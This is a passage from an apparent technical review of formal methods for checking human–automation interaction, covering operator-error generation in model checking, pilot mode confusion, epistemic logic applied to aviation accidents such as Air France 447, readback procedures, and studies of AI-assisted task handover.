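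This test used a known kind of accident, so it doesn't show that an analyst would have caught the fault beforehand. The search found the fault because the model included the delay in changing the beam's power. If an analyst had assumed that the power changed instantly, the original design would have passed.

A second method generates lapses of attention. It doesn't change the actions themselves, but lets the operator ignore the conditions on an activity, for instance by starting it at the wrong time, skipping it or stopping it early. In a simplified version of the painkiller pump, one such lapse was enough to cause harm. The prescription called for a 20-minute delay. The nurse pressed Up once, which set the delay to 10 minutes, then accepted the value too early and started treatment. The patient could take doses twice as often as prescribed.

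Bolton solved this by making the nurse review any new or changed prescription before starting the pump. This version passed with one lapse allowed. The search covered 210 million states and took 51 minutes. The result doesn't cover a nurse who also rushes through the review, which would be a second lapse.

Neither method estimates how likely an error is. A search that allows one error treats a slip that nurses make every day the same as one that nobody has ever made. Bolton's *Novel Developments in Formal Methods for Human Factors Engineering* describes a 2017 project that combined model checking with human reliability analysis to study how a pharmacy dispenses medicines. This combination allows analysts to rank errors by likelihood, but it again raises the question of where the probabilities come from.

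### How quickly the search grows

The main technical limit is state explosion. Each new part of a model can multiply the number of states, because each of its states can combine with every state of the other parts. Bolton measured this with an operator who had a single activity of n key presses. The formulas below fit the published counts exactly.

| Order of the key presses | Number of states | 8 presses | 24 presses | Time to check 24 presses |
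|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4n + 6 | 38 | 102 | 2.6 s |
| Any order, one at a time | (n + 2) × 2ⁿ + 4 | 2,564 | 436 million | 5.8 s |
| Any order, may overlap | 2 × 3ⁿ + 4 | 13,126 | 565 billion | 21.5 s |

The last formula contains 3ⁿ because each overlapping action can be Ready, Executing or Done independently of the others. The checking times are short because the model checker represents large groups of similar states together instead of listing them one by one.

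Generated errors also enlarge the search. For a task with four available actions and one correct one, the number of states rose from 10 with no errors to 174 with one error and 74,850 with four. Lapses of attention added fewer states. In a separate test, each lapse after the first added fewer than 200.

Real devices are harder to check than these test cases, mainly because they contain numbers. Bolton began with the full programming procedure of a commercial painkiller pump, the Baxter Ipump, and had to simplify it repeatedly. The safety property was that the pump must never let a patient take doses without a delay between them.

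| Version of the pump | What the model included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole programming procedure, as far as Bolton could establish it | Over 24 hours of preparation, then out of memory |
| Reduced | Four possible prescriptions, with no choice of units, security code, priming or alerts | Out of memory |
| Basic, with a nurse who may press anything | Dose, delay, on, off, start and stop | Passed in 129 seconds, 79 billion states |
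| Basic, with a nurse who follows the procedures | The same | Passed in 10.6 hours, 1.5 billion states |

Adding the nurse's procedures removed 98 per cent of the states, because a nurse who follows instructions reaches fewer of them than one who presses buttons at random. But the search took nearly 300 times as long, so the number of states is a poor guide to how long a search will take. The procedures needed 48 extra variables, which probably made each step of the search more complicated.

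The simplifications also removed places where a nurse could make a dangerous mistake, such as choosing the wrong unit on the full pump, which offers millilitres, milligrams and micrograms. Bolton says the aim was to study the method, and that verifying the actual pump might need a different approach.

In *Improving the scalability of formal human–automation interaction verification analyses*, Bolton, Zheng and colleagues (2016) later made the translation more efficient. The original program stored an execution state for every activity, but an activity's state mostly follows from the states of the actions below it. Computing it from those actions cut one version of the pump model from 4,072,083 states to 15,388, and the checking time from 90 seconds to under six. Other models shrank by only about half, and the number of states still grew exponentially with the number of tasks. Faster computers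 will help, but each extra overlapping action roughly triples the number of states.

Some things are difficult to represent at all. Model checkers work best with quantities that take only a few values, which is why the car in the example has only three moving speeds. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, put the limit for continuously varying quantities at about six. EOFM has no clock, so it can't be used to check whether a pilot will respond within four seconds. It also can't represent an operator breaking off one task for something more urgent and returning to it later, as the crews on the 737 MAX had to do when several alerts sounded at once.

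### Task models and cognitive models

A task model contains the steps an operator should take, but not the reasoning behind them. Cognitive models include that reasoning. In the programmable user models of Blandford, Curzon and colleagues, for example, the modelled operator chooses an action that seems likely to achieve its goal, based on its beliefs about how the machine works and the information on the display.

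In a cognitive model, errors arise from the modelled reasoning, so the analyst doesn't have to insert them. In a study of a vending machine, for example, researchers looked for errors in which a person achieves the main goal but forgets a later step, as when someone gets the chocolate and may walk away without the change. Later versions of these models include how noticeable a cue is and how much the person has to keep in mind.

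Bolton argues that the extra detail in the cognitive models is unnecessary for finding hazards. The two ways of generating errors can together produce every kind of error those models produced, including skipped, repeated, misplaced and unrelated actions. If pressing the wrong key causes an overdose, the machine needs to be fixed regardless of why the operator pressed it. Leaving out the operator's beliefs and memory also keeps the search smaller, which matters when checking a pump can already exhaust the computer's memory.

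This argument is good when the designer can make the machine tolerate the error, as with the radiation beam, but less convincing when the remedy depends on the person. To judge whether a dashboard light would help, an analyst needs to know when drivers forget about cruise control and what makes them look down. Bolton also accepts that these methods don't generate mistakes, meaning errors people make when they misunderstand the machine and intend the wrong action. A pilot who is sure that the autopilot is in a different mode may carry out every step of the wrong procedure perfectly. To reproduce that with generated errors, an analyst would need to allow an error at each step, and the search would soon become too large.

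A cognitive model can represent the false belief directly, but an analyst then has to validate the beliefs as well as the steps. The analyst can compare a task model with a manual or a recording of operators at work, but it is much harder to observe what operators believed at each step.

### Machines whose behaviour can be written down

To use either kind of model, an analyst has to write down every state of the machine it interacts with and the rules for moving between states. The radiation machine's controls fit into a few small diagrams. In the cruise-control study, Bolton and colleagues noted that every system they had examined used automation to control something. They left open whether the method would work for automation that analyses information, which is a large part of what AI systems do.

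Even the pump was difficult to model, because Bolton had little documentation of its internal workings and had to reconstruct them from the manual, hospital staff and the device itself. This was feasible because the pump has eight buttons and a small screen. An AI system that interprets camera images has far too many possible inputs to try them all, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that don't translate into a short list of rules.

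An analyst could let the modelled AI system do anything at any moment, just as Bolton let one modelled nurse press any button. A design that passed would be safe whatever the AI system decided. But few designs would pass, because the check would include cases where the system does the worst possible thing at the worst time. To get a useful result, the analyst has to rule out some of the AI system's possible behaviour, and the proof then holds only if the real system never behaves in those ways.

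## How do models represent what an operator believes a machine is doing?

A common method is to model what the operator believes about the machine as a second, simpler machine. The analyst runs the two through every possible sequence of events and looks for a point where they don't match. At that point the operator is in mode confusion, like a driver who has forgotten that cruise control is on. Bolton's generated errors don't include mistakes caused by such a false belief.

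Bolton and colleagues trace mode confusion to displays that give too little feedback about the machine's state, or to operators who misunderstand how the machine works.

### Two machines side by side

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) works through an incident from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed "altitude capture", the function that stops the climb at the chosen height. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off. A tenth of a second later, the captain dialled in a faster climb. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

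In fact, capture had armed. When the autopilot starts to level off, it enters a level-off mode and disarms capture. Choosing a new climb rate then cancels the level-off mode, so neither mode is left to stop the climb. The only warning is that a small window on the panel goes blank.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: its current mode and whether capture is armed. The pilot's picture has only one, which is whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. In this picture, capture stays on until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. The two agree as long as

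pilot expects a level-off ⇔ (capture is armed ∨ the autopilot is in level-off mode),

where ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or". A search of all possible sequences took 0.24 seconds to find this one:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb at a set rate | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Climb at a set rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
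| Aircraft nears the altitude | Level-off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a new climb rate | Climb at a set rate | No | No | Yes |

Leveson and Palmer had already found this flaw by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude. Rushby made that change and searched again. The search found that pressing "altitude hold" during the climb now disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it, which the manual analysis had not reported. Correcting that exposed a third mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during the level-off would think the capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby made the button do nothing at that stage, and the last search found no disagreement in any of the model's seven states. That result assumes the pilot knows the button does nothing then, because the rule that disables it also leaves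 what the modelled pilot believes unchanged.

Rushby then added a forgetful pilot, whose mental picture of the autopilot could become wrong at any moment. A light showed when capture was armed, and because the pilot checked it before every action, no action had an unexpected result. In this model, as in Bolton's model of cruise control with a dashboard light, the operator never fails to look at the light. Rushby also did not know whether the model matched the real autopilot, and presented the method as a way to find likely problems, not to prove that none exist.

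Degani and Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, also compare a machine with a user's model of it, but they pay more attention to the display and the manual from which the user builds that model. If the panel had no window for capture, "climbing with capture armed" and "climbing with capture off" would look identical, though only the first ends in a level-off. No amount of training would let a pilot predict from that panel whether the aircraft will level off, so the fault is in the display. Rushby mentions an autopilot, described by Degani and Heymann, whose pilots could not accurately predict the effects of some of their actions.

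### Beliefs about beliefs

A second state machine works well when the operator's beliefs concern only the machine, but it becomes awkward when the machine also has beliefs about the operator. Epistemic logic, which deals with what agents (people or machines) know or believe, has a compact notation for this. For a machine, "believes" means only that it holds an estimate and acts on it.

| Formula | Meaning |
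|---|---|
| K_pilot(p) | The pilot knows p |
| B_pilot(p) | The pilot believes p, perhaps wrongly |
| ¬K_pilot(p) | The pilot does not know p |
| B_system(K_pilot(p)) | The system believes that the pilot knows p |

An agent is said to know p if p is true in every possible state of the world that looks the same to that agent as the actual one. With the capture window missing, the pilot can't tell the armed state from the unarmed one, so the pilot doesn't know that capture is armed even when it is.

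Suppose an AI copilot detects another aircraft and leaves the avoiding turn to the pilot. If t stands for "there is traffic ahead", the copilot gives an alert unless it believes that the pilot knows t, written B_system(K_pilot(t)). The pilot assumes that the copilot would mention any traffic it had found.

| Has the pilot seen the traffic? | The copilot's belief about the pilot | Copilot | Pilot |
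|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Has seen it | Silent | Turns |
| Yes | Has not seen it | Alerts | Turns |
| No | Has not seen it | Alerts | Turns |
| No | Has seen it | Silent | Flies on |

To find the dangerous case in the last row, an analyst has to search for a state in which

t ∧ B_system(K_pilot(t)) ∧ ¬K_pilot(t).

The pilot's beliefs about the copilot matter too. If the pilot knew that the copilot might stay silent about something it assumed the pilot had already seen, the pilot would have a reason to look outside.

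A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 depended on a belief of this kind. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tells crews to climb or descend to avoid each other. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend. Just afterwards, TCAS told them to climb and told the crew of a Boeing to descend. The Tupolev crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The rules gave TCAS priority over a controller, but the Boeing crew's descent was safe only if the Tupolev crew believed that TCAS had priority.

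Rungta, Brat and colleagues argue in *Aviation Safety* that TCAS was certified as if it flew the aircraft, when it gives advice to pilots who may also be receiving different instructions. They built a simulation in which people and devices each have their own beliefs, and combined it with model checking. An analyst can change a starting belief, such as whether a pilot thinks TCAS overrules the controller, and explore what follows.

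### Two reconstructions of Air France 447

Researchers have tried these logics on the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed indicators disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", in which computers protect against a stall, to "alternate law 2", which lacks some of those protections. The pilot flying pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The French bureau BEA investigated the crash, although Wang and Pinto credit its conclusions to the American NTSB.

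Chen, Primiero and colleagues (2015), in *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic*, asked how strongly a pilot in that cockpit would have reason to believe that the aircraft was stalling. They defined

degree of belief in p = (look-alike states in which p is true) / (all look-alike states),

where look-alike states are those the pilot can't tell apart from the actual one. Their model contains the aircraft's real speed, altitude, attitude, thrust and outside temperature, along with the values that the pilot sees, which can be wrong if a sensor fails. Starting from normal cruise, they injected sensor failures and generated every combination that could follow, about 160,000 states.

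In 25 of those states the aircraft was stalling but the pilot's degree of belief in a stall was below 5 per cent, and in five of them it was below 1.5 per cent. In those five, the probes had frozen, the nose was up, the speed was very low, and the stall warning was silent because it switches off below 60 knots. Lowering the nose, which is the right response, would raise the speed and set the warning off again. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a separate indicator that stays on at low speed, so that fewer states look alike to the pilot.

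The percentages measure how informative the cockpit is, not what the crew thought. They also depend on how finely the analyst divides the world. If the pilot cannot tell one stall state from 49 non-stall states, the degree of belief in a stall is 2 per cent. Recording some hidden quantity in finer steps could turn those 49 states into 98 and roughly halve the figure, without any change to the pilot or the aircraft. The modelled warning never fails, so a modelled pilot who hears it is certain of a stall, but the real crew heard the warning and did not recognise the stall.

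Chen and colleagues say they did not aim to represent the accident accurately. Wang and Pinto summarise this line of work as showing that the pilots believed none of the cockpit signals, a much stronger claim than the 2015 paper makes.

Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, worked backwards from the pilot's action to the pilot's beliefs. Let s be the condition under which Ahrenbach counts a hard nose-up command as safe: the controls are in normal law and all three airspeed indicators show cruising speed. The argument runs as follows:

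1. s was false. The controls were in alternate law and two of the indicators showed a very low speed.
2. The pilot pulled hard nose-up.
3. By assumption, pilots act only if they believe the action is safe, so B_pilot(s).
4. Nobody can know something false, so ¬K_pilot(s).
5. By assumption, people who believe something also believe that they know it, so B_pilot(K_pilot(s)).
6. If the pilot had known that he did not know s, he would also have believed it, which contradicts step 5. So ¬K_pilot(¬K_pilot(s)).

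The pilot did not know that the action was safe, and did not know that he did not know. Ahrenbach checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

The proof is sound, but only its first two lines come from the Air France 447 accident. Ahrenbach also proved the general version, in which anyone who performs any unsafe action has the same gap in knowledge, and applied the same steps to two other crashes. The assumption in the third line rules out a pilot who pulls back in a startle before forming any belief, or who knowingly takes a risk. It also has an odd consequence here, because a pilot who believed s would have believed that all three indicators showed cruising speed, even though two of them plainly did not.

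Both reconstructions relied partly on hindsight. Ahrenbach wrote the safety condition by hand, knowing which mode change had mattered. Chen and colleagues knew that the warning cuts out at low speed, and an analyst who had left that out would have found no silent stall. Their search relied less on hindsight, since it generated the dangerous combinations from a list of possible failures. Still, neither study shows that anyone would have found the problem before 2009. Both also cover only a small part of what went wrong. According to btw.media's summary of the investigation, the BEA also found weaknesses in training, feedback from operators and certification.

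A later model of the same crash assumes that the record can't establish what the pilot believed. In *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues compute the mental states that could explain the crew's behaviour, assuming that people change their beliefs as little as they can when they get new information. They then look for patterns that match known biases. This is a more cautious use of an accident report, because different beliefs can lead a pilot to move the controls in the same way.

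Ahrenbach's main practical proposal is a monitor that runs during flight. If a pilot's command is unsafe in the aircraft's current state, the computer would infer that the pilot is unaware of something and would dim the less important displays until the pilot corrects the command. But the computer needs to know the aircraft's true state. On Air France 447, the computer's airspeed readings conflicted, and on the 737 MAX, a false sensor reading caused the trouble.

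### Pilots who draw every conclusion

Standard epistemic logic contains the rule

K(p) ∧ K(p → q) → K(q),

where → means "implies". Anyone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, automatically knows q. Applied repeatedly, the rule makes agents aware of every consequence of what they know, a problem called logical omniscience. Suppose a pilot reads "alternate law" on the panel and learned in training that alternate law removes stall protection. The modelled pilot then knows that the protection is gone. A real pilot with several alarms sounding may never put the two facts together, and a formal check could pass a cockpit that depends on pilots doing so. Both Air France models keep this rule.

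Wang and Pinto list three ways to model agents who miss some consequences of what they believe. One adds "impossible" worlds to those an agent considers, in which p and p → q are true but q is false, so the agent can believe the first two without believing q. Another, algorithmic knowledge, counts agents as knowing only what a specified procedure can work out from their information, and the procedure could have a limited number of steps. The third replaces ordinary logic with one that permits fewer inferences. All three require finding out which inferences people miss. Algorithmic knowledge looks the most useful for operator models, because experimenters could measure which conclusions pilots reach in ten seconds and set the procedure to match.

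An operator's picture of the machine is also hard to discover. Wang and Pinto describe a proposal to start from questionnaires, then refine and check the resulting model until the analyst has the smallest one that is safe. Rushby suggests starting from the training material and simplifying it as people do, by dropping the parts they rarely use. An imperfect picture is good enough for finding a flaw, because a design that misleads one plausible pilot will probably mislead others. It is much weaker support for a claim that pilots will not be confused, because that claim would have to cover every picture that real pilots hold.

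Few tools combine belief with time or probability. Chen and colleagues propose a second definition of belief for cases where the chance of each event is known. In their example, a machine breaks with probability 0.1 at each step and its user can't see whether it has broken. The user's degree of belief that it is broken is

0.1β / (1 − 0.9β),

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the user gives to later moments. With β at 0.5 the answer is 9 per cent, at 0.9 it is 47 per cent and at 0.99 it is 91 per cent. The analyst has to choose β, and that choice can matter more than the failure rate. They did not apply this version to Air France 447.

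Three other approaches address related gaps. Termine, Antonucci and colleagues allow ranges of probabilities where exact values are unknown, which suits human behaviour better than a single invented figure. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic* combines beliefs with equations for continuous motion, so that a proof could cover both what a pilot thinks the altitude is and how the altitude is changing. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) pairs an exhaustive search with a simulation that includes time. This last approach is probably the easiest of the three to adopt, because each tool can stay fairly simple.

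### When there is no list of modes

Rushby's comparison works because engineers gave the autopilot a short list of modes. A learned system, such as a neural network that detects aircraft in camera images, has no such list. Its designers can still add modes around it, such as "on", "off" and "handing over", and analysts can check those in the usual way. But an operator who is right about the modes can still misjudge what the system will do. The drivers in the test-track crashes, for example, wrongly expected automation in its normal mode to respond to the object ahead.

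Rushby proposes judging a design by the smallest mental model that can keep track of the system's behaviour. If that model needs too many states, the system is too complicated for people to operate reliably. For a learned system, a fully accurate model might have to be nearly as large as the network. Any model simple enough for a person to use would then be wrong in places, and the safety argument would have to show that it is accurate wherever an error would be dangerous.

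The standard definition of knowledge also fails when applied to the machine. If the system's state includes the full camera image, almost no two situations look the same to it. By that definition, it would "know" that there is traffic ahead whenever the traffic changes a few pixels, even if the network fails to detect it. An analyst has to define the system's beliefs by its outputs instead, for example by whether it reports an aircraft. A belief about the pilot is harder to define this way, because a learned copilot may have no identifiable output that corresponds to "the pilot has seen it".

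Instead of comparing modes, researchers could compare operators' predictions with the system's behaviour. They could show operators a range of situations, ask what the system will do in each, and then run the system to check. This produces an error rate rather than the specific sequence of events that Rushby's method produces, and the rate applies only to situations like those in the test. Even if an operator predicted correctly in all of 300 randomly chosen cases, the true rate of wrong predictions could still be as high as about 1 per cent. Operators would also need to be tested again after the system was retrained, because retraining could change its behaviour without changing any label on the display.

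## How do models represent communication and the handover of a task?

The simplest models treat communication as copying. One person sends a value, such as a compass heading, and it appears in another person's memory. A model checker can then search for misheard messages that would cause an accident. This works for scripted exchanges with a short list of possible messages. It works much less well for ordinary-language conversation with an AI system, or for the handover of a half-finished task, where the person leaving has to judge what the next person needs to know.

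Billings and Reynard found problems with information transfer in 73 per cent of more than 12,000 air traffic incident reports. *Model Checking Human–Human Communication Protocols Using Task Models and Miscommunication Generation* (Bolton, 2015) cites this figure as background to a method for checking spoken procedures.

### A clearance and its readback

The method uses EOFMC, which extends EOFM to teams. Several people can share one task, and each activity lists its participants. Its extra decomposition operator, "com", represents a message. When the sender speaks, every listener receives a value in the same step and stores it separately, so two listeners can remember the same message differently. Pointing at a display also counts as a message.

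Bolton modelled an air traffic controller who gives an aircraft a new heading, a pilot who is flying, and a second pilot who monitors. They follow this procedure:

1. The controller gives the heading by radio, and both pilots hear it.
2. The monitoring pilot reads it back. If the controller hears the wrong heading, they start again.
3. The flying pilot dials the heading into the autopilot panel.
4. The monitoring pilot points at the panel and reads the number aloud. If it differs from what the flying pilot heard from the controller, they dial and check it again.
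5. The flying pilot engages the heading.

The safety property is

G (heading change finished → heading on the panel = heading the controller chose).

With no miscommunication, the procedure passed a search of 6,410 states.

The translation program generates miscommunications by adding a faulty version of every message. In this version, the value sent and the value each listener hears can each be anything on the list of possible messages. Bolton used a short list of one correct heading and three wrong ones, so a clearance with two listeners has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible outcomes, 63 of which count as miscommunications. The analyst sets the maximum number of miscommunications, as with generated slips.

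One miscommunication was enough to defeat the procedure. The headings in this table are only illustrative, because the model labels them "correct" and "incorrect".

| Event | Controller | Monitoring pilot | Flying pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller gives the heading | Says 070 | Hears 070 | Hears 010 |
| Monitoring pilot reads it back | Hears 070 and accepts | Says 070 | Hears 070 |
| Flying pilot sets the panel | – | – | Dials 010 |
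| Monitoring pilot reads the panel aloud | – | Says 010 | Hears 010, as expected |
| Flying pilot engages the heading | Expects 070 | – | Engages 010 |

Both pilots had enough information to catch this error. The flying pilot heard 070 in the readback, and the monitoring pilot read out 010 after hearing 070 from the controller. But the procedure doesn't require either of them to compare those numbers, so the modelled pilots never do. A real crew might notice the mismatch, but a procedure that relies on this is weaker than it appears.

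Bolton changed the procedure twice and searched again each time:

| Procedure | Miscommunications it withstood | States in that search | Failed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6,410 | 1 |
| Pilots compare the dialled heading with what the monitoring pilot heard, and ask the controller to repeat it if they differ | 1 | 60,207 | 2 |
| Pilots settle any difference themselves, and the controller repeats the heading after the readback | 2 | 144,305 | 3 |

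The last version fails only if both pilots mishear the clearance as the same wrong heading, the controller mishears their readback as the right one, and both pilots mishear the repetition as the same wrong heading again. If people misheard one message in 100 at random, all three errors would occur in about one in a million exchanges. But a poor radio signal, or a pilot who expects a particular heading, could cause more than one of these errors, so assuming they are independent is as doubtful here as it is for an AI adviser and its human checker.

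Like the searches for slips, this one ignores how likely each error is, although people are much more likely to mishear a heading as one that sounds similar. Extra confirmations take up the time of busy pilots and controllers, and the method can't show when the added safety stops being worth the time.

The same approach can compare ways of confirming a message. Bolton and Bass describe a study of a team diagnosing alarms at a nuclear plant. In one version of the procedure, team members said whether they agreed with each other, and in the other they read information back. With readbacks, the modelled team reached the right conclusion despite any number of miscommunications, as long as nobody made more than one slip of attention. The team did worse when its members stated agreement instead.

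The 2015 method can't represent a message that never arrives. Bolton lists this as future work, but it is a serious gap for systems in which silence has a meaning. In the earlier example, the AI copilot sees another aircraft and says nothing, so the accident happens without any message to corrupt.

### Common ground

Common ground is what the parties to a joint task know, and know that they share. In 1991 Clark and Brennan described communication as a joint effort to build and update it. In their account, the listener has to give some sign of understanding, and both speaker and listener have to be satisfied that they understand each other well enough for their purpose. A readback is a formal way of doing this. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) use the theory in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover* to explain why people who hand over a task keep judging what they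 can leave unsaid.

Klein, Woods and colleagues applied the idea to teams, including teams with automated members, and described how common ground breaks down. With the silent AI copilot, the breakdown can sustain itself. A pilot who doesn't know about the other aircraft may take the copilot's silence as a sign that there is none, and so has no reason to ask. The copilot may then treat the lack of a question as further evidence that the pilot knows. Epistemic logic can describe this state, but a model also needs a rule for how the pilot and copilot might get out of it.

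People usually recover from a misunderstanding by noticing that something doesn't fit. A pilot who hears an odd heading may ask, "Did you say zero one zero?", which directs the controller's attention to the doubtful part. In Bolton's models, people detect a misunderstanding only at the comparisons written into the procedure, and they repair it mostly by repeating earlier steps. Repeating those steps may reproduce the error if its cause is still there.

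A model of joint work also needs a rule for when to interrupt. A simple one would be to speak up when

chance that the pilot doesn't know × harm if the pilot doesn't know > harm of interrupting.

If missing the traffic would be 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary alert, the copilot should speak even when there is only a 1 per cent chance that the pilot hasn't seen it. The expected harm of staying silent is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 times the harm of an unnecessary alert. This rule is hard to apply because the copilot has to estimate what the pilot knows, and the harm of interrupting changes from moment to moment. An alert that is harmless in cruise could make a pilot lose their place in an emergency checklist. EOFM can't be used to test such a rule properly, because it leaves out time and interruptions.

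### What a handover has to transfer

A clearance transfers one number. Someone taking over a task needs at least five kinds of information:

| What to transfer | Hospital example | Aviation example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the patient's blood pressure stable overnight | Level off at 5,000 feet |
| Current state | Latest readings and treatment | Runway in use and air pressure |
| Actions under way | A blood test with no result yet | A clearance that the crew hasn't read back |
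| Uncertainty | A diagnosis the doctor only suspects | An airspeed reading the pilot distrusts |
| Responsibility | Which doctor now has charge of the patient | Which pilot now has control |

The takeover request in a car transfers little beyond responsibility. Hospitals use standard handover formats that convey more information. SBAR covers the situation, background, assessment and recommendation. I-PASS covers the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions and plans for what might go wrong, and it ends with the receiver summarising what they have heard. This summary is a kind of readback in which the receiver states their interpretation instead of repeating a number.

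Bishop and colleagues report that medical errors and preventable harm fell significantly after hospitals introduced structured handover formats. This is good evidence for the formats, but it doesn't show which items in them matter most, because researchers usually counted later errors on the ward and did not measure what each receiver had understood.

Air traffic controllers use a different format. PRAWNS, for example, is a list of separate facts, and the incoming controller works out what they mean for the traffic. This is efficient because both controllers have the same training. An AI system may not interpret a list of facts as its operator would, so more of the meaning has to be explicit.

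The effort of checking information also affects what people hand over. Bishop and colleagues cite a study in which junior doctors preparing for a handover relied more on memory when a fact took longer to look up, and made more errors as a result. An AI system could help by looking up the facts. Several hospitals in Taiwan have used a language model to draft nurses' handover notes, which saved time, but a nurse had to verify the content. In another study, emergency staff who reviewed AI-written summaries found omissions and descriptions that misrepresented the case.

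### Combining a person's account with a machine's log

Bishop and colleagues tested whether an AI system could write a better handover report by combining two incomplete accounts, one from the outgoing worker and one from the computer's log. They had 13 students play a game loosely based on a nurse's shift. Each player had ten minutes to fetch items and carry messages for five patients in different rooms, with a two-minute memory test halfway through. The players, none of whom could finish, then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game.

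The log recorded movements, conversations started, and items picked up or delivered, but not what anyone said. The researchers' program turned the log and the player's account into short facts of fixed types, such as "Lily is in Room 1" or "Lily needs medicine". It matched the facts, marked those that conflicted, and removed any that were outdated, such as Lily's need for medicine once she had received it. The language model GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a report from the remaining facts. For comparison, the same model wrote reports directly from the log and the player's account.

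The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would save a successor. A report earned full credit for naming the right room, and partial credit for narrowing the search:

credit = 1 − (rooms still possible / rooms to search).

A report that narrowed the search from five rooms to two would score 60 per cent. False statements carried a separate penalty because they could send the successor to the wrong place. A combined score was the search effort that the report did not save plus three times the penalty for its false statements. The table gives medians.

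| Report | Search effort saved | Cost of false statements | Combined cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own | 159 | 136 | 1,151 |
| From the log alone | Less than the structured report | 0 | 275 |
| Structured, from both accounts | 549 | 46 | 370 |
| Written directly from both accounts | No significant difference from the structured report | 180 | 773 |

Combining the accounts saved more search effort than either did alone, but also carried over some of the players' mistakes. The reports from the log alone had the best combined score. Bishop and colleagues chose the factor of three themselves and don't base their conclusions on this score. Still, it shows that adding a person's account can do more harm than good if false information has serious enough consequences.

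The advantage of structured reports over directly written ones depended on the language model. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, direct reports saved the most effort, with no increase in false statements. Their combined cost was 203, against 233 for structured reports from the same model. The paper's discussion still describes this comparison as untested, although the results include it. With a strong model, structure is therefore useful less for accuracy than for tracing each fact to its source and inspecting the conflicts. The finished reports left out the source labels, so a successor could not have used those labels to judge which statements were uncertain.

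The players' reports also contained advice that the scoring did not cover. On average, 35 per cent of their clauses were about strategy, such as dealing with one patient at a time, and 56 per cent were about the current state. The structured program left out most of the advice. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the machine should reconstruct the state and the person should add intentions, strategy and warnings, labelled as unverified.

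Nobody in the study took over a game, so it measured reports rather than handovers. The log was also always correct, unlike the sensor readings on the 737 MAX, and it left out the conversations, which guaranteed that the players would have something to add to it. A language model helped extract the facts for scoring, although its agreement with human annotators was reasonably good.

### Taking over a boat

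A small Norwegian trial did include people taking over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a five-metre autonomous boat in a harbour, with an operator on shore. The team worked from a draft International Maritime Organization code for autonomous ships, which requires a ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for to enter a fallback state and notify its operator, who must be able to take control immediately.

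In the trial, the unusual condition was a diver's flag on a buoy, and the researchers raised the alert by hand. A version of GPT-5 received a camera image with up to 15 numbered paths drawn on it, selected one path or the option to stay in place, and wrote a short explanation. This took about 30 seconds. After the boat began to follow the chosen path, the researchers brought the operator to the control station.

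Moving the joystick transferred control gradually:

command to the boat = (1 − α) × automatic command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick command,

where α rises from 0 to 1. Halfway through, the boat receives half of the automatic command plus three-quarters of the operator's. For a short time both are steering, so "who has control?" has no simple answer.

The five participants were chosen from within the organisation. Three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. All five recognised the problem to some extent, took over safely and reached the nearest dock. But several did not fully understand whether the automation was acting or only making a suggestion, or what it was trying to do. They often overlooked the marks on the map showing where and when it had detected the hazard. They also found the text too long. One explanation was 48 words long and would take about 12 seconds to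 read at an ordinary pace. The boat, travelling at one knot, would move only about six metres in that time, but in a faster vehicle the delay could matter much more.

The success of all five takeovers is weak evidence that the handover worked, because the researchers had told the participants beforehand that they would need to take control and head for the nearest dock. The confusion is more informative, because it arose even though the participants already knew what to do. Christensen and colleagues recommend always displaying whether control is automatic, manual or shared, and putting short warnings directly on the camera image.

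### When messages have no fixed list of meanings

Bolton could generate every possible miscommunication because each message had only four possible values. An AI system that writes free text has no fixed set of messages. It can express the same warning in thousands of ways, combine a correct fact with a wrong one in one sentence, or leave out the fact that matters. An analyst can't search all these possibilities, and a readback would confirm only that the operator had received the words.

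A fluent message can also hide that the system has misunderstood the situation. Christensen and colleagues tested 21 combinations of models and settings on 40 harbour scenes with fires, signs, diver flags or people in the water. One of the 21, GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for identifying the hazard, explaining the danger and proposing an action. The weakest quarter of answers averaged 0.16 for identifying the hazard but 0.33 for the action. Some of these answers gave sensible general advice, such as slowing down or keeping clear, without recognising the hazard. An operator who reads "keep clear" can't tell whether the system has seen a diver's flag or an ordinary buoy.

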